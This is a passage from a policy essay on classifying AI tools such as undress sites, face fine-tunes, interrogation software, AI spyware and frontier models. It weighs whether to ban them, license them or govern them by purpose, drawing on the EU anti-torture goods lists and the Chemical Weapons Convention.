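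4. If it has such a use, is there a material risk of serious abuse, and can someone check users before they get access? If both are true, require a licence.
5. In every other case, leave the item off both lists and rely on other laws.

The comparison with less harmful tools comes from the EU's reasoning on gang chains. Without that comparison, thumbcuffs would pass question 2, because they hold a prisoner's hands.

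| Item | Use other than abuse? | Can someone check users first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Undress" site | Only if the person depicted agrees | Yes, but most sites don't | Banned, unless the site verifies consent |
| Fine-tune on one person's photographs | Yes, if that person agrees | Rarely, because makers publish the file | No clear answer |
| Emotion-recognition system for interrogations | Disputed | Yes, the seller knows the police force | No clear answer |
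| Commercial spyware with AI analysis | Yes, if a court can audit it | Yes | Licensed if auditable, otherwise a candidate for the banned list |
| Security-testing agent | Yes | Only if a provider hosts or sells it | Licensed in that case, on neither list if published |
| Frontier general model | Yes | Only for a limited group of users | Licensed with reduced safeguards, otherwise on neither list |

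The undress site is the easiest to classify. An official can see its purpose from the front page, and a tick box does not show that the person in the photograph agreed.

The fine-tune is much harder to classify. An actor might commission an adapter of her own face for a film, and a stranger might train a nearly identical one from her publicity photographs. An official could not tell from the two files which maker had her consent. A site could require proof of consent before accepting an upload, but that would be a duty on hosts rather than an entry on a list.

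The answer for the interrogation system depends on disputed science. *Coercion without contact*, a 2026 editorial by Perez-Sales in the Torture Journal, describes AI systems that score a suspect's credibility from facial expressions, gaze, voice and speech. Border and security agencies have tested one called AVATAR. The editorial reports that laboratory accuracy does not carry over reliably to real interrogations, and argues that nobody in detention can genuinely volunteer for such a test.

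A police force would say that the system detects lies. If it can't, it loses that use, but that alone doesn't make it abusive. The abuse would come from what interrogators can still do with it, such as frightening a suspect with a false result or watching live stress measurements to see when the suspect is weakest. An official would have to settle the scientific dispute before answering question 2, and the maker might sell the same software to companies that don't interview people in custody. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions doesn't cover police interrogations, because it applies only to work and education.

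Perez-Sales also describes software that recommends the order of questions and the conditions of an interrogation to maximise psychological pressure. This software is easier to classify because it works through pressure, as a shock belt works through pain. It is a good candidate for the banned list, although drafters would have to distinguish it from software that helps police plan ordinary interviews.

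AI analysis could make spyware more or less intrusive. Without AI, a police force can read only as many messages as its staff have time for. A program that summarises everything on a phone and maps the owner's contacts removes much of that limit. It could also show officers only the messages that a warrant covers, though it would still process the rest. The case for banning spyware depends largely on whether a court can audit its use, and the audit would now have to cover what the program inferred as well as what it copied. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), advises states to avoid AI systems that can seriously affect human rights if nobody can meaningfully audit them. But an official can't tell whether a product is auditable by looking at it from outside.

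A security-testing agent is an AI system that plans and carries out an attack on a client's network with little human help. A company that hosts one can make customers prove that they control the target, for instance by placing a code on its website. If the developer publishes the agent and it runs on an open model, nobody can require that proof. The same program therefore belongs on the licensed list or on no list, depending on how people get it.

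The frontier model also has to be divided. Officials could license a version with reduced safeguards for a few thousand organisations, much as the US government did when it partly lifted its order of June 2026, but they could not check every member of the public who uses the ordinary version. Even question 1 is less simple than it looks, because Khlaaf and colleagues point out that attackers can extract training data and parameters by querying a model. A company that supplies only answers may therefore give away part of the model as well. Their conclusion that debates about publishing weights are futile goes too far, because a provider can limit or notice suspicious queries, while nobody can recall a published file.

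### Banning by purpose: the Chemical Weapons Convention

Several of these items are hard to place because their purpose doesn't show in the product. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with the same problem by banning toxic chemicals according to their purpose. It covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Under Article II, every such chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose.

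The treaty permits four kinds of purpose:

- peaceful work, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not use a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including riot control

OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet from 2000, calls this rule the general purpose criterion. It explains that the definition had to be broad because many ordinary commercial chemicals can also be used as weapons, but not so broad that it obstructed their peaceful use. For hardware, the treaty uses a design test instead. A shell or spray tank is a chemical weapon only if it was specifically designed to harm people by releasing toxic chemicals.

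The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which resemble the anti-torture lists. Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers especially dangerous chemicals with "little or no use" for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that pose a lesser risk and that industry may make in bulk.

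But the annex says that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They determine what states have to report and what inspectors check. A state may even make small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical, such as the nerve agent sarin, for protective or medical research. For Schedule 3, the least strict of the schedules, the UK government's company guide *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) says that a site must file a declaration in advance if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year.

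Chlorine shows how the purpose test works. It was used as a weapon in the First World War, but it isn't on any of the three schedules. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* puts annual production at more than 55 million tonnes, too much for any inspection system to follow.

Chlorine is toxic, so the treaty's definition applies to it. But a cylinder of chlorine at a waterworks is not a chemical weapon, because the operator intends it for disinfecting water, which is a peaceful purpose, and one cylinder is a sensible quantity for that. If a soldier takes the cylinder to gas a village, it becomes a chemical weapon, although the gas, the container and the schedules have not changed. OPCW (2022) found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016. The cylinder had ruptured and released a substance that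 irritates the airways.

The finding came more than five years after the attack. A purpose test can classify the cylinder correctly, but often only after someone has used it. The condition on quantities sometimes gives an earlier warning. A small laboratory with many tonnes of an ingredient for nerve agents could not plausibly claim the stock was for research.

An AI law on this pattern would forbid people to make, hold or supply any model or tool for a listed kind of abuse. It would treat the stranger's adapter differently from the actor's, and it would not need amending when a new tool appeared. The number of copies of a file means little, but other quantities could contradict a claimed purpose. Someone who uploads hundreds of models of real people, as one Civitai user did, would have trouble showing that each person had agreed.

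The law could also have schedules that only trigger reporting, and these could use rough measures such as computing power. Khlaaf and colleagues object that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, but this matters less if a developer who crosses the threshold has to file a form than if it loses a sale. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Reporting schedules would not resolve Khlaaf and colleagues' other objection, that small models built for a specific military task can fall below any such threshold.

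AI would be much harder to inspect than chemicals. A chemical plant is large and its stocks are heavy, whereas an adapter file fits on a phone. Inspectors might be able to visit the data centres where companies train the largest models, but they could not search home computers for adapters.

The treaty also provides some evidence for the worry that a list makes whatever it omits look acceptable. Its annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. According to The Trench, Russia nonetheless tends to emphasise the schedules over the purpose test, and this has influenced its position on chlorine.

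### Listing by safeguards or by buyer

A government could also decide an item's tier by its safeguards. The EU already does this for general image generators, which it bans only if they lack adequate protection against abuse. Parliament's simpler position in March 2026 would have exempted any system with effective safety measures that prevent users from making such images, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A similar rule for handcuffs would restrict only pairs without the second lock that stops them from tightening on the wrist.

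This design suits hosted services, where the same model may be safe with a filter and dangerous without one. It also gives providers a reason to improve their filters. But testers have to judge whether a safeguard will keep working against tricks nobody has tried yet, and users can remove safeguards from published weights. A safeguard test would have classified the public version of a frontier model sensibly, but it would do little about the adapters.

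Controlling the buyer avoids most of these technical questions. SIPRI suggests that states extend their military end-use controls to AI models going to certain high-risk destinations and users, where the models might be diverted or used in grave violations of human rights. This approach suits spyware and interrogation systems, which have few customers, mostly governments. It would be useless against an undress site, whose customers are anonymous members of the public.

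Lawmakers could combine a purpose-based offence with a short list of examples. The list would make clear to the owner of an undress site that the site is illegal, and the offence would cover an adapter that no entry describes. The British offence on child abuse image generators comes close to this, since it covers any "thing" made or adapted to create the images. Extending it to other abuses would be harder, because a court would have to decide whether the people depicted had consented or what a tool was for. A wide offence might also deter lawful developers, as Germany's law on hacking tools did.

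### Who has proposed two lists for AI?

Nobody appears to have proposed copying both anti-torture lists for AI models, fine-tunes and tools. Several organisations have proposed parts of the idea.

In 2021, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) proposed something close to the two-list model. It asked states to ban AI applications that no one can use without violating human rights law, such as social scoring by governments and systems that sort people on discriminatory grounds. It also asked for moratoriums on the sale and use of other high-risk systems until adequate safeguards are in place. It wanted remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as identifying faces in a crowd, to stop at least until authorities can show that it meets privacy standards and has no significant problems with accuracy or discrimination. It also called for strong export controls on surveillance technology.

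The proposed bans resemble a banned list on the normative reading, because they cover systems that cannot be used lawfully. But a moratorium differs from a licensed list, because no buyer, however trustworthy, can get permission while it lasts. The office also did not draw up a list of products that a customs officer or developer could consult.

The AI Act turned some of these ideas into law. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as risk-based: it sets stricter requirements for riskier systems, and its first category is prohibited practices. The Act's categories apply to the European market, and EDRi noted that companies could still export a system banned in Europe.

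In *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, Amnesty International objected that legislators seemed ready to allow exports of the same technologies they were considering banning at home. It pointed out that China had used surveillance systems from companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands in programmes targeting Uyghurs. In another statement, Amnesty, campaigning with more than 155 other groups, called for a ban on both the use and the export of intrusive surveillance systems. Together with the EU's existing licences for surveillance exports, such an export ban would have come closest to the anti-torture model. But it would have covered the practices that the AI Act prohibits, and most of those depend on where someone uses a system.

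SIPRI's proposals concern the licensed side. It suggests new list entries for sensitive AI technologies, and asks states to say which uses of AI should trigger export controls and which, such as fully autonomous weapons, call for especially strict controls. It also reports that, after many years of discussion, states have not agreed which military and security uses of AI are too risky to allow. The drafters of the anti-torture lists, by contrast, could start from a prohibition that nearly every government accepts.

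Anti-torture campaigners have not tried to extend their lists to AI in general. A document in the Atlas of Torture, an online collection on torture and its prevention, calls the EU's division into prohibited and controlled goods "a good model", but it is discussing weapons and devices for police. The treaty that Amnesty International and its partners propose covers only equipment for using force on people and expressly excludes surveillance equipment.
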